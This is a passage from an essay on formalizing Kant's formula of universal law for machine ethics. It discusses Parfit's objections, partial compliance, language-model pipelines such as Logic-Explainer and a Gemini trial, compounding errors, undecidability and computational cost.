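4. Karli also wills to act on her maxim. By R5, R6 and R1, acting on it implies that she is hired over Jan, so she wills that too.
5. R2 rules out willing both, and FULL forbids her to prepare.

The mistake is in F2. By R1, a cause always brings about its effect, so if both candidates prepare, each must beat the other. A careful programmer might not write F2, but Olson illustrates causal laws with a statement of the same form: making a false promise causes anyone who makes one to have money to travel. Such a statement can be harmless until the universal law makes everyone do the act at once.

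Without F2, the maxim passes, because there is a possible world in which both women prepare and Karli gets the job. The contradiction would return if the law required everyone to *act on the maxim* instead of just doing the act, because under R6 each candidate's preparation would then cause her success. Olson's law refers only to acts, so this contradiction doesn't arise.

A more realistic version of F2 would use probabilities, but the programmer would then have to decide which ones to compare. The invented figures below give Karli's percentage chance of achieving her purpose, assuming that she and Jan are equally good candidates and that nobody would lend to her if she were honest.

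| Maxim | Only Karli does it | Everyone does it | Everyone but Karli does it | Nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare, to be hired | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Murder the rival, to hold the job securely | 90 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Make a false promise, to get travel money | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Korsgaard holds that the test forbids acts that work only because they are exceptional. A programmer might therefore write a rule that forbids any act that works less well when everyone does it than when only Karli does. That rule forbids all three acts, including preparing.

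The programmer could instead ask whether Karli gains by joining in when everyone else does the act. Preparing would then pass (50 if she joins in, 20 if she doesn't) and the false promise would fail (0 either way). But murder would also pass (30 against 0), because someone whose rivals are trying to kill her does better by killing them.

Comparing "everyone" with "nobody" correctly forbids murder (30 against 50) and permits preparing, but it wrongly permits the false promise, since Karli gets no money either way. A program gets all three cases right if it requires that, when everyone does the act, joining in helps Karli and she is no worse off than if nobody did it. But such a program compares chances of success rather than checking for a contradiction.

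### How many people have to fail

Parfit (2002) turns examples like these into a general dilemma. Let U say that everyone accepts the maxim and acts on it, and let S(x) mean that x succeeds. O'Neill sometimes takes Kant to forbid a maxim if not everyone could succeed in acting on it, that is, if ¬◇(U ∧ ∀x S(x)). Parfit objects that this forbids becoming a doctor or trying to win an Olympic gold medal, and that it forbids rescuing people in danger, since some rescues are bound to fail. O'Neill could reply that rescuers don't prevent each other from succeeding, whereas coercion takes away the victim's power to act. But taking the last free tennis court also prevents someone else from taking it.

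Parfit thinks that Kant's own argument about false promises relies on a weaker condition, that *nobody* could succeed (¬◇(U ∧ ∃x S(x))). This permits killing, coercing and stealing whenever it pays, because some of those who tried would succeed. He concludes that the criterion is "either much too weak or much too strong". A compromise would forbid maxims whose universal adoption greatly reduces the number of people who can succeed, but that would condemn buying only second-hand books and giving surprise parties (an example he takes from Barbara Herman).

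The dilemma is a problem for formalizers because "everyone fails" and "someone fails" are easy to write in logic, but most important maxims fall between the two.

### Rare circumstances and partial compliance

Suppose that lenders believe promises to repay as long as borrowers keep at least 80 per cent of them. Of 1,000 borrowers, 50 are in the circumstances described in Karli's maxim, and the rest are honest. If her maxim becomes a law, those 50 break their promises and the other 950, or 95 per cent, keep theirs. Lenders therefore still believe promises, Karli gets her money, and her maxim of lying passes the test.

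If a share q of borrowers meets the circumstances and a share h of the others is honest, the share of promises kept is (1 − q)h. With q at 5 per cent, trust survives as long as h is at least about 84.2 per cent. Karli's maxim therefore passes in a town where 90 per cent of the others are honest (85.5 per cent of promises kept) and fails where only 84 per cent are (79.8 per cent kept). The test is thus more permissive about lying when her neighbours are more honest.

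The errors also add up. Suppose there are five such maxims, covering travel, weddings, furniture, school fees and vets' bills, and each applies to a different 5 per cent of borrowers. A program that tests them one at a time passes all five. If people act on all five, a quarter of borrowers lie, so only 75 per cent of promises are kept and trust collapses.

These results assume that lenders don't judge each kind of loan separately.

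A maxim can also be narrowed on purpose. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes because so few people have that name. Excluding the name as morally irrelevant would require a definition of relevance, which Singh doesn't have and leaves to future work. A stronger objection is that a condition in a maxim should determine when to act, and a man's own name can't do this because it is always true of him. This objection rules out names but not other details, such as those in Parfit's example of a thief who steals only from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*, which Hoesch and Sticker (2021) discuss in *Parfit’s Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*.

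An ordinary liar doesn't need such tricks to pass the test. Parfit points out that most liars act on the maxim "lie when that would benefit me", not "always lie". Even if everyone acted on it, most statements would still be true, because deceiving people seldom benefits the liar. If lying were beneficial in one conversation out of ten, 90 per cent of statements would be true, and listeners who applied the lenders' standard would still believe them. Singh's premise that nobody believes a falsehood everyone utters would never apply. Parfit grants that false promises may be different, since promising might not survive if everyone thought it permissible to lie whenever it benefited them.

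Testing maxims by universal practice can also rule out harmless ones. One of Parfit's examples is the maxim of having no children in order to have more time to work for the future of humanity. If everyone acted on it, humanity would die out, but if only one person in twenty did, the work would get done and nobody would be harmed.

A program could calculate how well an act achieves its purpose at every level of compliance from 0 to 100 per cent. In the example of the lenders, false promises would work until more than a fifth of borrowers made them. Having no children would work at much higher levels. Kant's test uses only the result at 100 per cent, where both have stopped working, so it classes them together. The results at lower levels would distinguish them, but someone would have to decide which level matters, and Kant's formula specifies only 100 per cent.

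### Cruelty, and lies that save lives

Suppose a man hurts Jan because he enjoys watching people suffer. The corresponding law is that everyone who wants this enjoyment hurts somebody. The practical reading yields no contradiction in conception because, as with killing out of hatred, he gets what he wants immediately. FULL yields no contradiction in the will either, because the only necessary end it specifies is being alive, and cruelty needn't kill anyone.

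Other accounts of willing handle this maxim better. On Kleingeld's account, which appeals to the means to one's future ends, the maxim could fail the test, at least if the cruelty is severe enough to stop people pursuing their ends. Parfit suggests that nobody could rationally will a law of torturing others for amusement. This fits his view that facts about what is good or bad give us reasons, whatever we desire. A program based on his view would need a list of these reasons and a way to weigh them.

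In Parfit's most damaging example, a German civilian lies to the police during the Second World War to help Jews escape. Suppose the lie works because most Germans think it wrong to lie to the police, and the police would believe nobody if everyone thought such lies permissible. The civilian's maxim would then defeat its own purpose if everyone accepted it, just as Karli's false promise does.

Korsgaard's defence of lying to Bill doesn't help here, because it relied on Bill hiding what he wanted, whereas the police can search openly. There is also no obvious mistake in the facts or the encoding. Both lies work only because other people are honest, but they have different purposes. The practical reading checks whether an act achieves its purpose, not whether the purpose is worth achieving.

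### Right acts on wrong maxims

Even a correct verdict on a maxim may not settle whether an act is permissible. Parfit imagines an egoist whose only maxim is to do whatever would be best for himself, and who saves a drowning child because he hopes for a reward. He can't will egoism as a universal law, since he would suffer from other people's egoism. The formula therefore seems to imply that he acts wrongly in saving the child. Parfit calls a maxim like this *mixed*, because only some of the acts it leads to are wrong.

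Hoesch and Sticker reply that the formula judges maxims, and that an act is permissible if somebody could do it on at least one permissible maxim. People can save children out of concern for them, so the rescue is permissible. The egoist's maxim is still defective. He does no harm if he takes medicine that nobody else needs, but he would have taken it even if someone else had been dying without it. Herman makes a similar point against Parfit about a reformed gangster who regrets what he used to be ready to do as well as what he did.

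A program could apply this rule by searching for a permissible maxim that fits the act, but it would find one like the maxim about strawberries and Spinoza for almost any theft. Hoesch and Sticker therefore allow a maxim to mention only morally relevant properties, which they define as those that affect our reasons for willing a state of affairs. This restriction keeps the search from succeeding too easily, but the programmer must first give the program an account of those reasons.

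Parfit (2017) prefers to drop maxims, in the sense that includes general policies, and to ask what *all* of us could rationally will rather than what each of us could. He thinks that Kant's formula works with these two revisions. A machine applying the revised formula would test a description of the act itself, but it would need information about everyone's reasons.

### What Herman, O'Neill and Wood leave to compute

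Herman holds that people need some moral knowledge, which she calls "rules of moral salience", to describe their actions before they apply the test. Someone who has this knowledge notices that an act deceives or injures a person, and knows that the strawberries don't matter. The test then sets up presumptions against certain kinds of action done for certain kinds of reason, such as deceiving people for profit. Special circumstances can rebut these presumptions.

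Her account explains most of the encoding errors, and part of it is well suited to automation. A presumption that circumstances can rebut looks like a default rule, so a program could apply a list of such presumptions to new cases and record which exception defeated which rule. But Kant's formula doesn't determine which features belong in the list, so a programmer would have to supply the salience rules, and with them much of the moral judgement that the formula was supposed to replace.

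O'Neill replies that the test applies to the principle underlying a person's conduct, so the maxim being tested should not contain arbitrary details. According to Hoesch and Sticker, she sometimes treats judgements about whether acts are right as secondary in Kant's theory. On this view, a machine could examine only principles that people had stated sincerely. Hoesch and Sticker find this view too limited, because some acts, such as murder, ought not to happen whatever principle lies behind them.

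Allen Wood regards the formula of universal law as Kant's first and most abstract statement of the moral principle, which the later formulas complete. On this view, counterexamples don't refute Kant, because he never meant the formula to decide every case by itself. A program could use the universal-law test to detect people who make exceptions for themselves, and use the formula of humanity to judge cruelty and lies that save lives.

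That is a sensible division of labour, and Korsgaard agrees that the formula of humanity easily handles killing out of hatred. However, Parfit notes that Kant himself recommended the formula of universal law for deciding which acts are wrong. Parfit also finds the requirement to respect people's dignity as rational beings too vague to settle hard questions. Olson objects that Lindner and Bentzen's formalization of the formula of humanity rests on an informal and subjective notion of "affect".

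## Language models, real maxims and scale

In both Singh's and Olson's examples, a person wrote the maxims, chose the background facts and put both into logical notation. Singh built only the formal test, but describes it as the middle part of a larger "ethics engine". An input parser would turn a real situation into a maxim for the test to evaluate, and an output parser would turn the result into an instruction.

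Singh illustrates the missing parser's task with a military drone that could bomb a weapons factory, although shrapnel would probably hurt civilians in the hospital next door. The parser should produce a maxim of bombing a factory beside a hospital, in wartime, to end the war quickly. It has to include the hospital in the maxim and leave out irrelevant details such as the factory's colour. Singh suggests using rules of thumb for "moral closeness" or training a program to learn maxims, but develops neither idea.

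Even a perfect parser might not help much here. On the practical reading, the test checks whether bombing such factories would still end wars soon if everyone at war did it. The deaths in the hospital don't affect that, so the verdict is probably the same whether or not the maxim mentions them.

Olson also assumes that somebody has already formulated the maxim, and uses Oedipus to show that this is a serious limitation. Oedipus killed a stranger on the road who was his father. A parser given the whole story might output "I will kill my father", which is true of the act but isn't the principle he acted on. The parser needs information about how the agent saw the situation, and a fuller description of the act can make the maxim less accurate.

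### A possible pipeline

Language models are obvious candidates for the parser because they can read an ordinary description and write logical formulas. Suppose Karli tells an assistant that she will promise to repay Jan next month, that she won't be able to, and that she needs the money for a trip. A pipeline could then work as follows:

1. A language model states her maxim, which is to make Jan a false promise in order to have travel money.
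2. The model lists relevant non-moral facts, such as that lenders don't lend on promises they disbelieve.
3. It translates the maxim and the facts into the prover's language.
4. A short program replaces the names with variables to produce the universal law.
5. A prover searches for a contradiction while a model finder searches for a structure in which everything is true together.

Olson has defined an operation for stage 4, and Singh used existing tools of the kind stage 5 needs. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Logic-Explainer, a system that has versions of stages 2 and 3 for a different moral test. For stage 1 there is a small trial with Google's Gemini, described below. None of these projects combines all five stages.

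### A language model checked by a solver

Logic-Explainer doesn't universalize anything. It explains why an act is wrong by finding which of six moral foundations the act violates, such as care, fairness or authority. For the statement "I crushed the frog", it works like this:

1. A separate program labels the agent (I), the action (crushed) and the thing acted on (the frog).
2. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo guesses which foundation the act violates and writes sentences to explain why.
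3. The same model translates the sentences into Prolog, a language of if-then rules. Here the rules state that crushing is compression, that compression is a pushing force, and that a frog is an animal.
4. A solver works backwards from each possible violation. One rule states that physical harm to an animal violates care, so the solver tries to show that crushing is physical harm and that a frog is an animal.
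5. If the solver arrives at the violation that the model guessed, the explanation counts as valid. Otherwise, the system keeps only the sentences that the solver used, asks the model for missing premises and a new guess, and tries again.

Quan and colleagues tested this on 311 statements from ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral scenarios, and compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The last two rows of the table give F1 scores for naming the right violation. F1 combines the share of violations a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

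| | Chain of thought | Logic-Explainer, no refinement | Logic-Explainer, three rounds | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, 166 easy statements (%) | 22.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | – |
| Valid explanations, 145 hard statements (%) | 10.3 | 31.7 | 55.2 | – |
| Right violation, easy (F1) | 54.5 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 85.1 |
| Right violation, hard (F1) | 54.1 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 83.4 |

On the hard statements, refinement raised the share of valid explanations by 23.5 percentage points but the F1 score by only 0.3. "Valid" means that the solver and the model agree, even if their answer is wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so a current model would presumably score higher, but validity and F1 would still measure different things.

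The refinement loop would be risky in a Kantian system because the model already has a conclusion to support when it searches for missing premises. Quan and colleagues also ran the loop with the correct violation supplied by human annotators, and within four rounds the solver verified explanations for 247 of the 311 statements. People completed the other 64 by adding sentences by hand. A Kantian version could likewise keep adding facts about lenders until the expected contradiction appeared. It would be safer to have the model write the facts before it receives the maxim or a proposed verdict.

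Another risk is that the solver treats two predicates as the same if their word vectors, lists of numbers that represent how people use the words, are similar enough. In the proof about the frog, "pushing force" matches "physical harm" with a score of 0.823, above the threshold of 0.5. The same match would imply that gently pushing a dog off a sofa does it physical harm. In Karli's case, loose matching might treat an honest promise as a false one. Exact matching has the opposite problem, since a rule does nothing if the model writes its predicate slightly differently. In Ganascia's printed program, one mismatched name disabled the universalizing rule.

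Logic-Explainer's rules are also too simple for Kant's test. Under Olson's law about false promises, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to *somebody*, but Logic-Explainer's if-then rules can't introduce an unnamed person. A Kantian pipeline would need a more expressive logic, which would make the translation harder.

### Asking a language model to universalize

A simpler approach is to leave out the prover and ask the language model for a verdict. Sanwoolu (2025) tried this with Gemini in *Kantian deontology for AI*. Sanwoolu told Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to state his maxim and test it as a Kantian would. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini gave three more.

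| Maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven, even though it wastes energy and resources | fails |
| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient | probably fails |
| Use the oven because I can't afford a better one | could pass or fail |
| Use it this once, and work towards a more sustainable solution | probably passes |

The prompt leaves out why Harry used the oven and whether he knew it was inefficient. Any of the four maxims could be his, and a better language model couldn't identify which one without more information from him. If the pipeline picked a maxim that passed, it would permit Harry to use the oven whatever his reasons were.

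Gemini rejected the first maxim because universal use of inefficient appliances would deplete resources and harm the environment. That treats a bad outcome as a contradiction, as the critics did with the maxim about marrying a man. On the practical reading, Harry would still get the bread he wants unless the ovens used up the fuel. Sanwoolu also criticizes Gemini for reasoning from consequences. She argues instead that Harry can't will the law because he will sometimes need the resources it depletes.

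Sanwoolu takes Gemini's attention to Harry's poverty as a sign that such models can simulate sensitivity to morally relevant facts. One scenario can't show how reliably they do this. A better test would use pairs of situations to check, for example, that the maxim changes when a promise was made under threat but not when only the person's name is different.

The trial is part of a larger argument that AI systems can follow Kant's formula without being moral agents. Sanwoolu agrees with critics that machines lack the free will and autonomy that Kant required of moral agents, but denies that applying a principle requires either. In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she compares machines to children, who learn honesty by imitating adults before they are fully formed moral agents.

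This is convincing for contradictions in conception, since Isabelle has no will and could still prove that a false promise wouldn't get Karli the money. It's less convincing for contradictions in the will. Sanwoolu chose the formula of universal law partly because Kant's other formulas make stricter demands about rationality and the will, but her argument about Harry depends on the resources he will need, and a machine may never need them. The program therefore has to test the maxim as if a person held it, and somebody has to decide whose needs count. One option is the programmer, as Hooker and Kim chose.

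Sanwoolu also responds to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who objects that Kant's formula judges maxims without telling anyone how to form them. In Dancy's example, causing pain is wrong, but it is not wrong if the pain is a legal punishment, and it is wrong again if the court convicted the person unjustly. Each new fact reverses the verdict, so somebody has to know which facts to include in the maxim before applying the test.

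People do this by practical judgement, which on the interpretation Sanwoolu adopts includes revising a general maxim in light of a particular case. She argues that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, have a functional equivalent in self-attention. Self-attention weighs each word in relation to the others, which lets a model distinguish the meaning of "lies" in "Speak no lies" from its meaning in "He lies down".

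That example shows a different kind of sensitivity to context. The neighbouring words determine what "lies" means, but not whether a threat releases you from a promise. A language model may well have learned the answer from its training text, but the evidence for that would be its answers to many such cases, not its use of self-attention.

Sanwoolu discusses a promise, made under duress, to give a man called Toby $5,000. The agent revises "always keep promises" to allow breaking promises made under duress, and Sanwoolu holds that the revised maxim can be a universal law. On the practical reading, whether it can depends on which act the maxim describes. Suppose Toby is holding you captive. A maxim of breaking such a promise to keep your money passes, because you could keep the money even if everyone did the same. But a maxim of making the promise to be released, knowing that you won't pay,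 fails, because if everyone did that, Toby would have no reason to believe you. A language model could reasonably generate either description.

Sanwoolu proposes training a system by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The system would observe how a Kantian agent acts and learn to form and test maxims in the same way. But behaviour often fits several maxims. A grocer who charges fair prices out of duty and one who does so to keep customers may charge the same prices, so the training data would also have to include the agent's reasons.

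### How errors combine

A pipeline can fail even if each part is fairly reliable. If the model gets the maxim right with probability m, and each of n facts right with probability f, and the errors are independent, then everything is right with probability m × fⁿ. With a maxim that is right 90 per cent of the time and five facts that are each right 95 per cent of the time, this is

0.90 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.70.

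The figure falls to 54 per cent with ten facts and to 32 per cent with twenty. These figures leave out translation errors. If the model also has to translate the maxim and five facts into logic, and gets each translation right 97 per cent of the time, the 70 per cent falls to 58 per cent.

The errors probably aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can affect several statements. If the model mistakes Karli's loan for a gift, for example, it may get every fact about repayment wrong. With the same individual error rates, the chance that the maxim and all five facts are right could range from 65 per cent, if no two errors occur together, to 90 per cent, if they overlap as much as possible.

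The verdict can be right even when some of the inputs are wrong, because a false fact doesn't affect it if the proof doesn't use that fact. In Olson's system, extra facts can only turn permissions into prohibitions, so a missing fact can lead only to a wrong permission and a false one only to a wrong prohibition. Missing facts may be more common than false ones. In a manual review of a sample of Logic-Explainer's failed explanations, about 82 per cent lacked a premise that someone could plausibly add.

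A person can check a prohibition fairly quickly, because Isabelle lists the facts that the proof used. If the model supplied twenty facts and the proof used three, the person has to check only those three, the maxim and their translations. A permission comes with no such list, because it may be wrong due to a fact the model didn't supply, and that fact could be anything.

### Why permission is harder to confirm

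Even with all the right facts, a program can't always confirm that a maxim is permissible. In Olson's system, a maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from the facts and the two suppositions about the agent's will. A prover that generates every possible proof, starting with the shortest, will eventually find a contradiction if one follows. Otherwise, the search may never end, and until it does, a later proof could still produce a contradiction.

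A better search method can't remove this limit. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) recounts that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary formula of first-order logic is valid. If a program could confirm every permission, you could run it alongside the prover, and one of the two would always stop with an answer. Since a programmer can write any first-order problem into the background facts, the two programs together could decide every such problem, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

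A model finder can confirm some permissions by finding a structure in which the facts and both suppositions are true. For some logics, running a proof search alongside the model search always settles the question eventually. One procedure lists everything provable while the other goes through the finite models. Stenseke gives the example of propositional dynamic logic, which describes what computer programs do.

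Some consistent first-order theories have no finite model. For example, a file might contain the statements that everybody borrows from somebody richer, that nobody is richer than themselves, and that if Bob is richer than Jan and Jan is richer than Karli, then Bob is richer than Karli, and likewise for everyone else. In any finite town, the richest person has nobody richer to borrow from, so all three statements can be true only if there are infinitely many people. The prover will find no contradiction and the model finder will find no finite model, so neither search will show whether the statements are consistent.

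Olson adds a default rule that a maxim is impermissible if nobody can prove it permissible. This fits the definition of permission, because both refer to what is provable in principle, but a working program has to stop searching at some point. If it finds no contradiction within a minute, it might treat the maxim as permitted, but the default rule would forbid the maxim, because the program hasn't proved it permissible either. A sensible program would report one of three results: a contradiction, a model, or neither. The programmer would then decide how to handle "neither", and a drone should probably be more cautious than a writing assistant.

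A programmer can avoid undecidability by limiting the file to a fixed list of people and acts. Ten people give 100 possible facts of the form "x makes y a false promise", and so 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations. Good solvers avoid checking most of them. But the number of people can change the verdict. The maxim of playing tennis while the courts are empty defeats its own purpose in a town with sixty players, but a program that checked only towns of up to three people would always find an empty court.

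### The cost of larger problems

Some problems that a computer can solve in principle take too long in practice. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Stenseke reports that Felix Lindner and colleagues showed that a program can check a plan against deontological principles, which judge acts by rules or duties, in time proportional to the size of the input. The corresponding utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The deontological check assumes that somebody has already classified the acts as right or wrong. Kant's formula is supposed to produce that classification, so the result does not show that the formula itself can be applied quickly.

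Stenseke also estimates how many steps it takes to apply the golden rule. If you judge acts by your own preferences, the number of steps is at most proportional to the number of acts times the number of preferences. If you include everyone else's preferences, you also multiply by the number of other people. Two acts, five preferences and eight billion people require 80 billion steps. A computer can manage that, but someone first has to find out what all those people prefer. Stenseke gives no comparable figure for the categorical imperative, because the number of steps depends on the agents' mental capacities and on what they expect of one another.

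The choice of logic also affects how much computation is needed. Deciding whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete in several standard modal logics. It becomes EXPTIME-complete, which guarantees exponential time in the worst case, if there are several agents and the logic can express common knowledge, where everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Kleingeld's argument that promising collapses immediately depends on people knowing the universal law. Representing this as common knowledge would lead to the higher complexity. Stenseke mentions one defeasible deontic logic that avoids these computational demands, but its obligations and permissions can apply only to single facts or their negations.

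Testing maxims together could also take a lot of computation. Five maxims of false promising can each pass alone and still destroy trust when people act on all five. A simple program would test every combination to find the largest set of maxims that everyone could adopt together. Stenseke uses the same arithmetic for choosing the best salad from a salad bar. Thirty ingredients, or thirty maxims, give 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years to test at one per second.

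Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. Such a machine would guarantee an optimal answer in every case, which a useful machine may not need to do. At present, Kantian researchers spend far more effort writing their files than running them. The files so far are tiny, and Isabelle checks the much longer proof of Gewirth's principle in under a second.

### How many maxims the systems have judged

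The table counts the maxims judged in the main examples.

| Source | Maxims judged | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | 3: lying, joking, lying to a murderer | Isabelle proofs |
| Olson | 3: a false promise, murder for a job, never helping | proofs on paper |
| Ganascia | 2: telling the truth, lying | answer set solver |
| Diekmann | 5 standards for judging outcomes | Isabelle/HOL |
| Sanwoolu | 4 about one oven | Gemini's answers, without proofs |
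| Quan and colleagues | 0 (311 statements, tested against moral foundations) | language model and solver |

Olson also says that a surgeon may cut into a willing patient to save the patient's life, because no contradiction would arise. This permission isn't in the count because the paper doesn't prove it. To confirm it, someone would have to describe a world in which all surgeons act this way and the operation still saves the patient.

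Only Singh and Olson have formalized Kant's test for maxims with a purpose, and together they judged six maxims. These weren't a random sample, since most are standard examples from the literature on Kant. Even if they had been, and all six verdicts were right for the right reasons, the results would be compatible with an error rate as high as 39 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A system would have to judge 59 randomly chosen maxims without a mistake to show that its error rate is below 5 per cent.

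The ETHICS dataset is large enough for such a test, but a statement like "I crushed the frog" gives no purpose, so it doesn't determine a maxim. A suitable dataset would include the agent's purpose and beliefs. It would also need agreed answers, but Kantians still disagree about suicide and lying to a murderer.
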